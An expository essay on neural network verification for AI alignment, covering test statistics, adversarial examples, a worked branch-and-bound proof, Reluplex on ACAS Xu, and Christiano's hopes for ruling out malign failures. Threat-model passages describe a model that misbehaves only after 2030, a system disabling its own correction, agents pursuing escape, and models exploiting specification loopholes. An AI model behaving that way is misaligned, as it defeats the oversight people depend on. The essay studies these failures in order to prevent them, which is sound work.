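# Neural network verification as a source of worst-case guarantees in AI alignment

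## What a guarantee over all inputs is

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained neural network has a stated property on every input in a given set. A neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of numbers, adds more numbers, and applies a simple nonlinear step, such as replacing negative values with zero. A training procedure adjusts these numbers until the network does well on a collection of examples. Developers then usually judge the network by running it on more examples and counting the mistakes.

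Computer scientists had worked on proofs about ordinary programs for decades before they tried the same with neural networks. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, became interested because a powerful system that fails badly just once may do irreversible damage, even if it performs well on average. They wanted a worst-case guarantee, an assurance that the system never fails too badly on any input it could meet, including inputs unlike anything in its training.

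### The claim

Let f(x) be the output of a network f on input x. The claim to prove is that f(x) satisfies a condition P for every x in a set X, called the input region. X and P together are the specification. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) write the claim with sets: if x belongs to X, then f(x) belongs to Y, the set of outputs that satisfy P. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) uses terms from program verification, a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. An input in X whose output violates P is a counterexample, and a single counterexample makes the claim false.

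A guarantee over all inputs involves no probabilities, so it covers every input regardless of how often it occurs, or whether it ever does. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) gives the classic reason for wanting such a strong guarantee, using the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. The circuit will perform only a negligible fraction of the possible multiplications in its lifetime, but its users want all of them to be right because they cannot know in advance which ones they will need.

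### What clean tests are worth

Three kinds of evidence can bear on such a claim: an average score on sampled inputs, a serious search for a counterexample that finds none, and a proof. The average score is by far the easiest to get, but a simple calculation shows that it gives little support to a statement about every input.

Suppose that trials are independent and that each one fails with the same unknown probability q. Before any testing, treat all values of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). After m trials without a failure, the probability density of q is (m+1)(1−q)^m, which piles up near zero as m grows. The chance that the next n trials are clean as well is the average of (1−q)^n under that density, and the integral comes to (m+1)/(m+n+1). The chance of at least one failure is what remains:

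n/(m+n+1)

A system that has completed a million trials without failure has about a one-half chance of failing at least once in the next million. Reducing that chance to 1% takes roughly 99 million clean trials. The odds are much worse for language models. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. After a thousand clean queries, the chance of getting through the next billion without a failure is about one in a million.

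Safety engineers reached the same conclusion long before. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked in continuous time and found that after any failure-free period, an observer with no other knowledge should give even odds that the system will last as long again. Civil aviation often required fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing a median time to failure of a billion hours by testing alone would take a billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 114,000 years.

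One can object that the uniform prior makes failure over a long run nearly certain before any testing, and an engineer may have good grounds for starting out more hopeful. Littlewood and Strigini accept this, but in their example the requirement is a median of a million hours and only a thousand hours of testing are feasible. The engineer more or less has to believe in the million hours at the outset, so the confidence comes from something other than the tests. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini thought the basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but the doubt had shifted to the test equipment and the method of judging whether an output is correct. They also wanted more attention to the probability that a system has no faults at all, and a proof is one of the few things that could raise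 that probability directly.

Tests can measure how often a model fails as well as whether it does. Jones and colleagues sample many outputs for each query and measure the fraction that show the unwanted behaviour. A query that looks harmless in one attempt may fail once in a thousand, and the highest of these rates grow in a fairly regular way as the number of queries rises. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This improves on counting clean trials, but it is still a forecast and depends on which queries were in the evaluation set.

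All of this also assumes that deployment resembles testing. Littlewood and Strigini say test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and Jones and colleagues' method draws evaluation and deployment queries from the same distribution. The passage of time alone can make this assumption false. If a model behaved well unless its input carried a date later than 2030, no amount of test data from earlier years would reveal the problem, and the formula above would give a more reassuring number after every clean trial.

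### Looking for failures on purpose

A tester can search for the worst case. The best-known products of such searches are adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) shows a photograph that an image classifier labels a three-toed sloth with more than 99% confidence. Changing each pixel by at most 0.0078, which a person cannot see, makes the classifier label it a race car, again with more than 99% confidence.

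The gap between average and worst case is not limited to images. Kohli and colleagues describe agents that matched humans on average at finding a goal in a maze but failed completely on some surprisingly simple mazes. A directed search found those mazes, which random sampling almost never produced. Go programs with high average performance can also be exploited, even though they train against opponents. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. These opponents won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, yet they were weak enough at Go that amateurs beat them. A follow-up, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), examined three defences and still described good worst-case performance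 as an unsolved problem.

In adversarial training, developers search for inputs on which the model fails, train the model on them, and repeat. This repairs the failures that the search finds. When the search stops finding failures, there may be none left, or there may be some that this particular search can't find, and the two cases look the same to developers. Kohli and colleagues report that many image models seemed robust against weak attacks and then scored essentially 0% against stronger ones. A failed search is still better evidence than a random sample with no failures, but how much better depends on how good the search was, which is hard to measure.

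### What a proof adds

Checking every input one at a time would show whether a guarantee holds, but it would take too long. Dijkstra's multiplier has 2^54 possible pairs of factors, and he estimated that trying them all, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. Image classifiers have far more possible inputs. A colour picture 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 numbers. If each may move up or down by at most two brightness levels, which is about the size of the change that turned the sloth into a race car, the number of possible pictures has more than 100,000 digits.

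Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but never show that there are none, and that a convincing argument for correctness has to use the mechanism's internal structure. Neural network verifiers use the network's weight matrices to reason about whole sets of inputs at once, for instance by computing limits that no output can exceed. A successful run produces a certificate, such as a checkable bound or proof, which shows that no input in the set violates the specification.

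A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete because they use approximations to save time. If the approximation is too loose, the verifier fails to prove a property that holds.

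Definitions of soundness and completeness differ slightly in how they treat false alarms, in which a verifier reports a violation that does not exist. Liu and colleagues treat false alarms as failures of completeness, as does the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which allows a sound verifier to raise them as long as it misses no violation. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) is stricter and requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine and its proofs to be valid. The important requirement for safety is common to all three definitions: if a sound verifier reports that a property is proved, the property holds.

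Even then, a proof is about a mathematical object. Littlewood and Strigini raised two worries about proofs of software, and both apply to networks. The first is that the proof, or the program that produced it, may contain a mistake, though they expected better techniques to reduce that risk a good deal. The second, which they thought more fundamental, is that a proof covers a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may not match the world. As a small example, computers round numbers, so a proof about f in exact arithmetic does not automatically hold for f on a chip. Liu and colleagues leave the effects of rounding on verification outside their survey.

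### One small box, or the whole input space

How much a certificate is worth depends heavily on X. The most common choice is a tiny region around one example. For a picture x₀ with the correct label "sloth", X might be every picture whose pixel values each differ from those of x₀ by at most some small amount ε, and P the condition that "sloth" scores higher than every other label. This property is called local robustness. The region is a box with one dimension per pixel value. Liu and colleagues note that measuring distance by the largest change in any pixel value is common because it leads to linear constraints. Mathematical convenience therefore had a large part in the choice, and safety requirements don't naturally take the form of a box.

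A local proof rules out every adversarial example inside its box. It does not cover another photograph of a sloth taken from a different angle, because that photograph lies far outside the box. Researchers often try the proof on each picture in a test set and report the share for which it succeeds. This share is again an average over samples, although each picture for which the proof succeeds has a guarantee for its own small neighbourhood.

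Requiring local robustness at every input would force the network to give every input the same label. Any picture of a sloth can be turned into any picture of a race car through a chain of changes, each smaller than ε. If every picture had to share its label with all its close neighbours, the label could never change along the chain.

A global property covers the whole input space, or a large part of it that is meaningful to the user. Suppose a network controls a car's brakes from two readings, speed and distance to the nearest obstacle. One global property is "for every speed and distance the sensors can report, if the distance is below the stopping distance, the network commands full braking". This covers every situation as the sensors describe it, and it can be written down exactly. The corresponding property for a picture classifier would begin "for every picture of a sloth", but no one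 has a formula for the set of sloth pictures, which is largely why the network is needed.

### Looking inside, and deciding what counts as failure

Transparency, also called interpretability, means understanding a model by examining its internal computation. Like verification, it does not treat the model as a black box. Its strength is that it can give reasons to expect a failure that nobody has yet triggered. In the model that misbehaves after 2030, an investigator might find a part of the network that works out the year and influences the choice of action. This would be alarming even if the model had passed every test, and an adversary could use it to decide where to look for failures.

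An explanation of a network's internals describes what the investigator noticed, usually on the inputs they studied, so it is not by itself a proof. If the investigator finds nothing sinister, there may have been nothing to find, or the tools may have been unable to show it, as with a failed search for counterexamples. To get a guarantee, someone would have to turn the explanation into a precise statement about f and then prove that the statement holds for every x in X, which is verification.

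Each of these methods also needs a way to judge which behaviour is bad. Alignment researchers call the person or system that makes this judgement the overseer. An overseer weaker than the model may miss what is wrong with its behaviour. One proposed remedy is amplification, in which a person or model has many copies of a model work on parts of a hard question, and so acts as a stronger overseer than either would be alone. An adversary can submit candidate failures to such an overseer one by one, but a verifier has to cover inputs that no overseer will see, so it needs P in writing.

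## How the first verifiers proved properties of networks, 2017–2018

In 2017 researchers began to prove specified properties of networks that performed small practical tasks. Earlier tools had handled only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of networks with 300 units. Their tool and its rivals work by computing a bound on what the network can output over a region of inputs, and splitting the problem into cases when the bound is too weak. Both operations are simple enough to do by hand on a tiny network.

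### One unit, two cases

Almost all the difficulty comes from the nonlinear step. If a network only computed weighted sums, finding its largest output over a box would mean maximising a linear function under linear constraints. This is called a linear program, and standard software solves it quickly. The networks in these early studies put a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, after each weighted sum. A ReLU computes max(0, z), so its graph has two straight pieces that meet at z = 0. The unit is active on the piece where it outputs z and inactive on the piece where it outputs 0.

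Whether a unit complicates verification depends on the input region. If z is positive for every input in the region, the unit is always active and outputs z unchanged. If z is always negative, the unit outputs zero. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) call both kinds of unit stable in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. A unit is unstable if z can take either sign within the region. No single linear formula describes an unstable unit, so an exact proof has to handle the active and inactive cases separately. With n unstable units there can be 2^n combinations of cases, which for 300 units is a 91-digit number. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete and expected their tool to do badly in the worst case.

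### A network small enough to verify by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which can be anything from −1 to 1. It has two hidden units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 + h2

The property to prove is that y is at most 2.5 for every input in the square. The two units receive z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2.

A tester might begin with a gradient search, which starts at some input and keeps moving in the direction that raises y fastest. From (0.2, 0.1), both units are active and y equals 2x1, so the search increases x1 until it reaches the edge of the square, where y is exactly 2 at every point. From (−0.5, 0.2), both units are inactive and y is 0 at every nearby point, so the search has no direction to follow. The same is true across a quarter of the square. After a thousand restarts the tester would have a list of twos and zeros and no violation,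 but failing to find a violation doesn't prove that there isn't one. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, rule out gradient methods as a means of proof because they cannot guarantee that the best point they have found is the best there is.

Interval arithmetic is the way to get a guarantee with the least computation. It carries a lower and an upper limit for each quantity through the network. The upper limit of a weighted sum is calculated from the upper limits of the inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of those with negative weights, and the lower limit is calculated the other way round. Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* that a program can do this alongside an ordinary run of the network with little extra computation. Here z1 and z2 both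 lie between −2 and 2, so h1 and h2 both lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. The attempt fails because 4 is more than 2.5.

It fails because the bound is loose. For y to reach 4, both units would have to output 2 on the same input. But h1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and h2 only at (1, −1). Interval arithmetic bounds each unit separately and ignores that both depend on the same x2.

A linear relaxation keeps that connection. Between z = −2 and z = 2 the graph of the ReLU runs flat from (−2, 0) to the origin and then climbs to (2, 2). A straight line from the first of these points to the last has the formula z/2 + 1, and the graph never rises above it. The verifier therefore drops the exact rule h = max(0, z) and requires only that h be at least 0, at least z, and at most z/2 + 1. These three conditions describe a triangle that contains the whole graph and some extra points besides.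 For general limits l and u with l below zero and u above it, the sloping line is u(z − l)/(u − l). Adding the two upper limits gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2

The x2 terms cancel, and since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 3. This is better than 4 but still not enough. The remaining slack comes from the extra points in the triangle. At the input (1, 0), for instance, the relaxation lets both units output 1.5, while the real units output 1.

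So the true maximum lies between 2, the value the search reached, and 3, the upper bound the relaxation guarantees. The relaxation would have proved y ≤ 3.5, and the search would have refuted y ≤ 1.5 at once. The limit of 2.5 lies between the two bounds, and cases like this take up most of a verifier's time. In experiments by Bunel and colleagues, properties that held or failed by a wide margin were likewise easy to settle, while those with a narrow margin were much harder.

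Branch and bound closes the gap by splitting the problem and bounding each part. Begin with the sign of z1.

- If z1 ≤ 0, then h1 = 0 and y = h2, which is at most 2. This part is finished, whatever the sign of z2.
- If z1 ≥ 0, then h1 = x1 + x2. With h2 still relaxed, the bound on y is 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1, which can be as high as 3, so this part needs a second split.
  - If z2 ≤ 0, then h2 = 0 and y = x1 + x2, which is at most 2.
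  - If z2 ≥ 0, then y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1, which is at most 2.

The three cases cover the whole square, and y is at most 2 in each, so the property holds. The list of cases with their bounds is a certificate that anyone can check. Two units could have required four cases, but the bound for z1 ≤ 0 was tight enough that this case didn't need to be split again. In a network with hundreds of units, whether the proof finishes depends on avoiding splits like this.

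A verifier can also split the inputs. Here it can cut the square into three strips, with x1 from −1 to 0, from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1. Within each strip z1 and z2 have narrower limits, so the sloping line sits closer to the ReLU. The relaxation bounds y by about 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4 respectively, which proves the property without reasoning about signs. Splitting the inputs suits networks with few of them. For a picture with 150,528 numbers, halving every input range once would produce 2^150,528 boxes.

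### Reluplex and its rivals

Reluplex, short for "ReLU with simplex", searches for a counterexample until it finds one or proves that none exists. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. The program assigns a number to every quantity in the network, even if some of the numbers are inconsistent with each other, and then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time.

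In the worked example, the program would look for an input with y above 2.5. It might try h1 = 2 and h2 = 0.6, which require z1 = 2 and z2 = 0.6. But x1 is half of z1 + z2, so x1 would have to be 1.3, which is out of range. Lowering h1 to fix this forces h2 up, and the conflict comes back. When the program has repaired the same unit a set number of times (five, in Katz and colleagues' experiments), it splits that unit into its active and inactive cases. Because it delayed the splits, the program often had to split only about 10% of the units before the tightened bounds settled all the others.

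Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours each. Two of the four logic solvers answered none, and the other two answered two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, quickly answered the three queries that needed no case split and ran out of time on the other five. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

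This made programs like Gurobi look unpromising, but the way the problem was written down probably had a lot to do with it. Gurobi solves mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs where some of the variables must be whole numbers. To encode an unstable ReLU, add a variable a that equals 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is inactive. For a unit in the worked example, the conditions are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 2a, h ≤ z + 2(1 − a)

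The conditions force h = z when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0. Such a solver typically starts by letting a be any fraction between 0 and 1. Adding the last two conditions then gives 2h ≤ z + 2, which is the sloping line h ≤ z/2 + 1 again, so the solver begins with the linear relaxation and branches from there. The 2s in the conditions come from the limits on z. Katz and colleagues used one very large constant instead. With 1,000 in place of 2, the starting bound on y would be 1,001.

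Tjeng and colleagues computed tight bounds on each unit before running the solver. They used interval arithmetic first, then slower linear programs only for units whose sign was still undetermined. Their verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier err, and it handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs.

Numbers like that were possible because the input regions were small boxes around single images, where most units are stable. In the worked example, if x1 only ranges from 0.5 to 1 and x2 from −0.4 to 0.4, both units are always active, so y is exactly 2x1 and neither unit needs to be split. On one classifier of handwritten digits, Tjeng and colleagues' program took 3.5 seconds per image on average, and it did not branch at all for at least half of the images. When they computed the limits as if the input could be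 any image, the average rose to 58 seconds.

Reluplex and the verifier by Tjeng and colleagues are complete in theory. Other researchers gave up completeness and used a relaxation without splitting. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) used the triangle relaxation without solving the linear program. They showed that a single backward pass through a slightly altered copy of the network gives a valid bound. In the worked example, the pass starts at y, multiplies by the slope 1/2 at each hidden unit, and carries the result back through the weights. This gives coefficients of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 for x1 and 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 for x2. Adding the two constants gives the earlier bound, x1 + 2.

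Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, bounded the slope of the output instead. If each input stays within ε of the centre of the box, y can rise above its value at the centre by at most ε times the largest sum, anywhere in the box, of the absolute slopes of y in each input. In the worked example, the centre is (0, 0), where y = 0, and ε is 1. If the two ReLUs have slopes s1 and s2, each between 0 and 1, then y has slope s1 + s2 in x1 and s1 − s2 in x2. The absolute values of these slopes sum to twice the larger of s1 and s2, which is at most 2. So y is at most 2, which proves the property without splitting it into cases.

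Finding the worst combination of slopes is easy for two units, but for many units it resembles a well-known hard problem. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore relaxed the problem once more, to a semidefinite program, in which the unknown is a matrix. Standard software can solve such programs, though rather slowly for large networks. In the worked example, this loosens the bound from 2 to 1 + √2, or about 2.41, which is still enough. However, the method covered only networks with one hidden layer.

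Both groups wanted bounds quick enough to compute during training, so that the finished network would be easy to certify. On handwritten digits, Wong and Kolter trained a network that provably errs on at most 5.8% of test images, even if an attacker changes every pixel by up to a tenth of the brightness range. Raghunathan and colleagues guaranteed an error rate of at most 35% against the same kind of attack. Each figure depends on having trained the network with that group's bound. Later that year, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) noted in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* that the earlier relaxations were loose on networks trained in any other way. Their tighter relaxation gave meaningful guarantees on three such networks.

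### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier mainly on ACAS Xu, a system then in development that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers had stored the advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft hardware had enough memory. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together took up less than three megabytes.

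Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading relative to one's own, and the two speeds. The previous advice (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height (nine values) determine which network to use. Each network scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

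Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues did not think these were enough to rule out faults in the networks.

One of the ten properties, number 3 in the table below, requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and coming towards the aircraft. In the formal version, the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead. Its heading is nearly opposite the aircraft's, at 3.10 radians or more. The aircraft's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960, so the two planes are less than a second apart. The score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest of the five.

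| Property, in plain words | Networks tested | Result | Average time per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 undecided | 2.7 hours (proofs) |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 8 minutes (proof), 39 minutes (refutations) |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 11 minutes |
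| 4. Slower intruder ahead and moving away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 5 minutes |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Undecided | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |
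| 9. Intruder nearby, previous advice "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

Across 171 combinations of property and network, Reluplex proved the property in 130, refuted it in 36 and ran out of time on 5. Proving property 1 on 41 networks took about 1.5 million case splits in total, far fewer than the 2^300 possible on/off combinations of a single network's ReLUs.

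Reluplex also refuted some properties. For property 8, it found an input on which the network's output differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown signs of this fault, and Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address it. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but they later judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks had a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder was far away. The mistake in that case was in the specification, which experts had written in a few lines about a system they knew well. They learned that it was wrong only because a verifier returned counterexamples.

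Katz and colleagues proved that their method is sound in exact arithmetic, but their program used rounded numbers for speed. They added checks to keep the accumulated error small and said that these checks do not guarantee soundness. The properties are also limited in what they cover. Property 3, for example, rules out only one piece of bad advice at one moment. Whether an aircraft that follows the networks' advice will avoid the intruder depends too on how both aircraft move afterwards, which Katz and colleagues left to future work.

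The Reluplex paper also tested local robustness on one of the networks, using five arbitrary inputs and boxes of five sizes around each. For one input, the smallest box took 6 seconds to verify, and a box ten times as wide took four hours. For another, the tool proved robustness in the two smallest boxes and found a counterexample in each of the three larger ones. Robustness can also be checked for all inputs at once by running two copies of the network side by side and requiring that nearby inputs always get nearly equal scores. This limits how far scores can move but allows labels to differ, so it doesn't force the network to give one answer everywhere. But the check doubles the number of ReLUs and has to cover the whole input space instead of a small box, and Reluplex managed it only on small networks.

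### From days to two minutes

These problems became a standard test for later verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the original running times as ranging from seconds to days, with some runs that never finished. That competition allowed 116 seconds per problem, and the next one kept the limit (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Reluplex's proof of property 6 took more than 1,500 times as long. The organisers chose the limit so that all 186 problems would fit into six hours, so it does not measure how fast the tools are. A tool that runs out of time scores nothing on that problem. Hardware has also improved, and most entrants now use graphics processors.

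Better methods made a large difference. Bunel and colleagues ran several verifiers on the ACAS Xu problems, each on a single processor core. Reluplex settled 79% of the problems with a limit of two hours per problem, while their own branch-and-bound program settled 98% with a limit of one hour.

Bunel and colleagues had noticed that the competing tools were all forms of branch and bound, and differed mainly in how they split the problem and how they bounded each part. Planet, which Ruediger Ehlers presented in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017), uses the triangle relaxation but builds its approximation of the network only once. Reluplex uses a looser relaxation that omits the sloping line and, in the worked example, would bound y by 4, no better than intervals. Bunel and colleagues' program recomputed every limit after each split, as with the three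 strips above, and chose each split by quickly estimating which one would improve the bound most. It took 1.8 seconds per case, compared with 0.3 for Reluplex and 0.0015 for Planet, but it needed far fewer cases.

### Why anyone could write these properties down

Every input to an ACAS Xu network is a physical quantity with a known unit and range. Distance runs from zero to about 60,000 feet, angles run from −π to π, and speeds go up to 1,200 feet per second. An engineer can therefore express "directly ahead and approaching" with a few inequalities, and a box in the input space corresponds to a situation that a pilot would recognise. Each output is the score for one piece of advice. Engineers could also compare the networks with the lookup table, which already gave the intended advice for a large number of situations.

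Knowing the range of each input is not enough to define a useful property. Pixel values also have known ranges, but no single pixel means anything, so researchers who verified image classifiers in the same years fell back on small boxes of pixel values around labelled pictures.

A broad property was harder to prove than a narrow one, even with only five meaningful inputs. Property 7, that the network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large, was easy to write down but covers nearly every distance, angle and speed the network can receive. It was the only one of the ten properties on which Reluplex reached no verdict for any network.

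## What alignment researchers hoped verification would add, 2018–2019

In February 2018, a year after Reluplex appeared, Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, published a blog post called *Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance*. He listed verification, adversarial training and transparency as possible ways to stop systems far more powerful than the ACAS Xu networks from ever failing catastrophically. His examples of verification were Reluplex and the certified defences of Raghunathan and colleagues.

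He said he was an outsider to all of these areas and that none of the proposals were new, but he wanted to explain why he still had some hope. He thought the difficulty of worst-case performance was one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with ordinary machine learning might be impossible.

### Malign and benign failures

Christiano's hope depended on narrowing the set of failures to rule out. In what he called a benign failure, a system meets a situation it can't handle and performs badly, as when a household robot drops a tray because the lighting is unusual. In a malign failure, the system stays competent but pursues a goal that nobody intended, as when the robot locks its owner out of the control panel so that it can finish a task.

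He thought that removing every benign failure was neither necessary nor possible. Benign failures can do great harm when the stakes are high, as human incompetence can, but only malign failures consistently push the world in a direction people would reject. A competent system that fails this way may also prevent people from correcting it. In another online discussion in 2018, he described the harder problem as a model that fails by dismantling the mechanism meant to correct it. Retraining can't repair such a failure, so it must not happen even once.

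A guarantee against malign failures also requires less of the model. Christiano guessed that labelling every slightly altered photograph correctly probably takes a larger network than labelling most of them correctly, but a great many models might never choose an action designed to break their own training. He hoped that a model could do its job while staying far from anything irreversible.

The two kinds of failure are not always clearly distinct. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants and then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. A small error in the prediction would be harmless by itself, but it gives a powerful search the wrong goal. Christiano hoped to avoid this by aiming for corrigible behaviour instead of optimal behaviour, though he called this hope highly speculative. A corrigible system is, roughly, one that accepts correction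 and helps people stay in control.

A participant in the 2018 discussion argued that if people use an AI system for something as large as helping to prevent nuclear war, avoiding catastrophe is part of all its reasoning and can't be handled as a separate, limited task. Voting among several copies protects against scattered mistakes, but not against many small decisions that are wrong in the same way. Christiano agreed that he had spoken carelessly and said he was concerned with a particular class of failures. A proof that rules out malign failures would therefore not rule out a catastrophe caused by a non-malign mistake.

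Christiano assumed that an overseer considerably smarter than the model would recognise malign failures, and he hoped to build this overseer by amplification. The task was then to find a model that never gives an output the overseer would judge catastrophic. He thought earlier researchers had been so pessimistic about reliability partly because they imagined models much smarter than their overseers.

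### Failures that a search leaves behind

Even with an overseer like that, adversarial training misses some failures. Christiano illustrated this by assuming that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. A year-long search would then find 24 failures, and doubling the search time would find one more. If deployment then exposes the system to situations a million times as fast as the search did, another 20 failures would appear within a year. The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact formula, only on later failures being harder to find and the world being much larger than the training procedure.

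Christiano illustrated what transparency could add by imagining aliens who use human evolution to breed mathematicians. In tests, the humans always solve the problems they get. But if the aliens looked inside the humans' heads, they might discover that the humans cooperate only because they think they will die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they saw a chance to escape.

He thought this approach suited malign failures especially well. A network becomes intelligent through training, so a part that was never active during training can't be intelligent. A competent malign failure would have to use parts that were active in training, where an investigator could study them. But if developers keep training away the failures they find with their tools, they may end up with failures that the tools can't detect.

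Verification would cover the inputs that neither an adversary nor an investigator thinks of. In a 2019 interview, excerpted in *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview* (Bensinger, 2019), Christiano named the same three approaches. He said a fundamental limitation of adversarial training is that the adversary won't think of everything, and he described verification as in some sense a response to that.

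### Complexity, and the hope of slack

Christiano saw two problems with verification: complexity, meaning the amount of computation a proof requires, and specification. He thought complexity might be surmountable because developers can train a network to be easy to verify and choose an "easy" property that it satisfies with slack, meaning by a wide margin. The limit of 3.5 in the earlier worked example had such slack. He concluded only that the approach was "not clearly doomed".

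There has to be a margin between the threshold and the bound that the verifier computes. A model may be nowhere near disabling its own oversight in practice, but the best available bound on the relevant output can still cross the threshold because the relaxation is loose. Training for verifiability is meant to close the gap between the computed bound and the model's actual worst-case output.

### A slow model as the specification

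Christiano thought specification looked, at first sight, like an unfixable deal-breaker. "Ahead and approaching" can be written as a few inequalities, but no one knows how to write "catastrophic" that way. He offered three ways around the problem but considered none satisfactory on its own.

One was to use the overseer as the specification. If the overseer is a person or a group of people, there is no formula for its judgements, so developers would have to train a model S that predicts them. Let S(x, y) be positive if the overseer would call output y catastrophic on input x. The claim to prove is

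S(x, f(x)) ≤ 0 for every x in X

If S is a neural network too, f and S together make up one larger network, and existing verifiers apply to it in principle.

This moves the difficulty from f to S, which may itself be wrong. Christiano thought it still helped, because only f has to run when people use the system. S can therefore be very slow, and developers can spend the extra computation on making it reliable. Verification would then turn a slow, reliable model into a fast, reliable one.

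Later that year, DeepMind researchers considered a learned specification in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which proposed training AI agents on a learned model of what the user wants. They hoped to verify properties such as leaving the off-switch alone and avoiding side effects. They warned that a proof is only as useful as the learned specification is accurate, and that a model trained to be easy to verify might exploit loopholes in the specification. In the notation above, if S wrongly approves a catastrophic output, f can produce that output and still pass, and training f to pass may make such outputs more likely. They suggested continually updating the specification with user feedback, but each update changes the statement to be proved, so a proof against the old specification doesn't establish that f meets the new one.

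### Passing trust up through amplification

Christiano's second idea was to build the specification in stages. It assumes that the overseer comes from amplifying a simpler process H, such as one person answering questions, and that developers already have a model of H they trust.

1. Amplify the trusted model by combining many copies of it. The combination is an ordinary program that calls a network, so it is a mathematical function and can serve as a specification.
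2. Train a faster model to do the same work, and prove that its output is acceptable to that specification on every input.
3. Treat the faster model as trusted, combine many copies of it into a more capable overseer, and repeat.

The specifications need not grow without limit, because each round starts from copies of a fast model instead of copies of the whole previous overseer. Getting started is difficult because the first trusted model imitates a person, and there is no earlier trusted model to verify it against. Christiano suggested restricting that model to a small range of questions, using a weaker model for which guarantees are easier to get, or leaving the person out and beginning with a simple, explicit core of reasoning. He thought each option was plausible but did not work them out.

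The later rounds also have a weak point. In the 2018 discussion, another participant observed that a model needs more than good behaviour to be trusted as the next overseer. The overseer in each round must also be able to detect bad behaviour in the next model, which even an entirely harmless model could do poorly, and the next model must inherit that ability.

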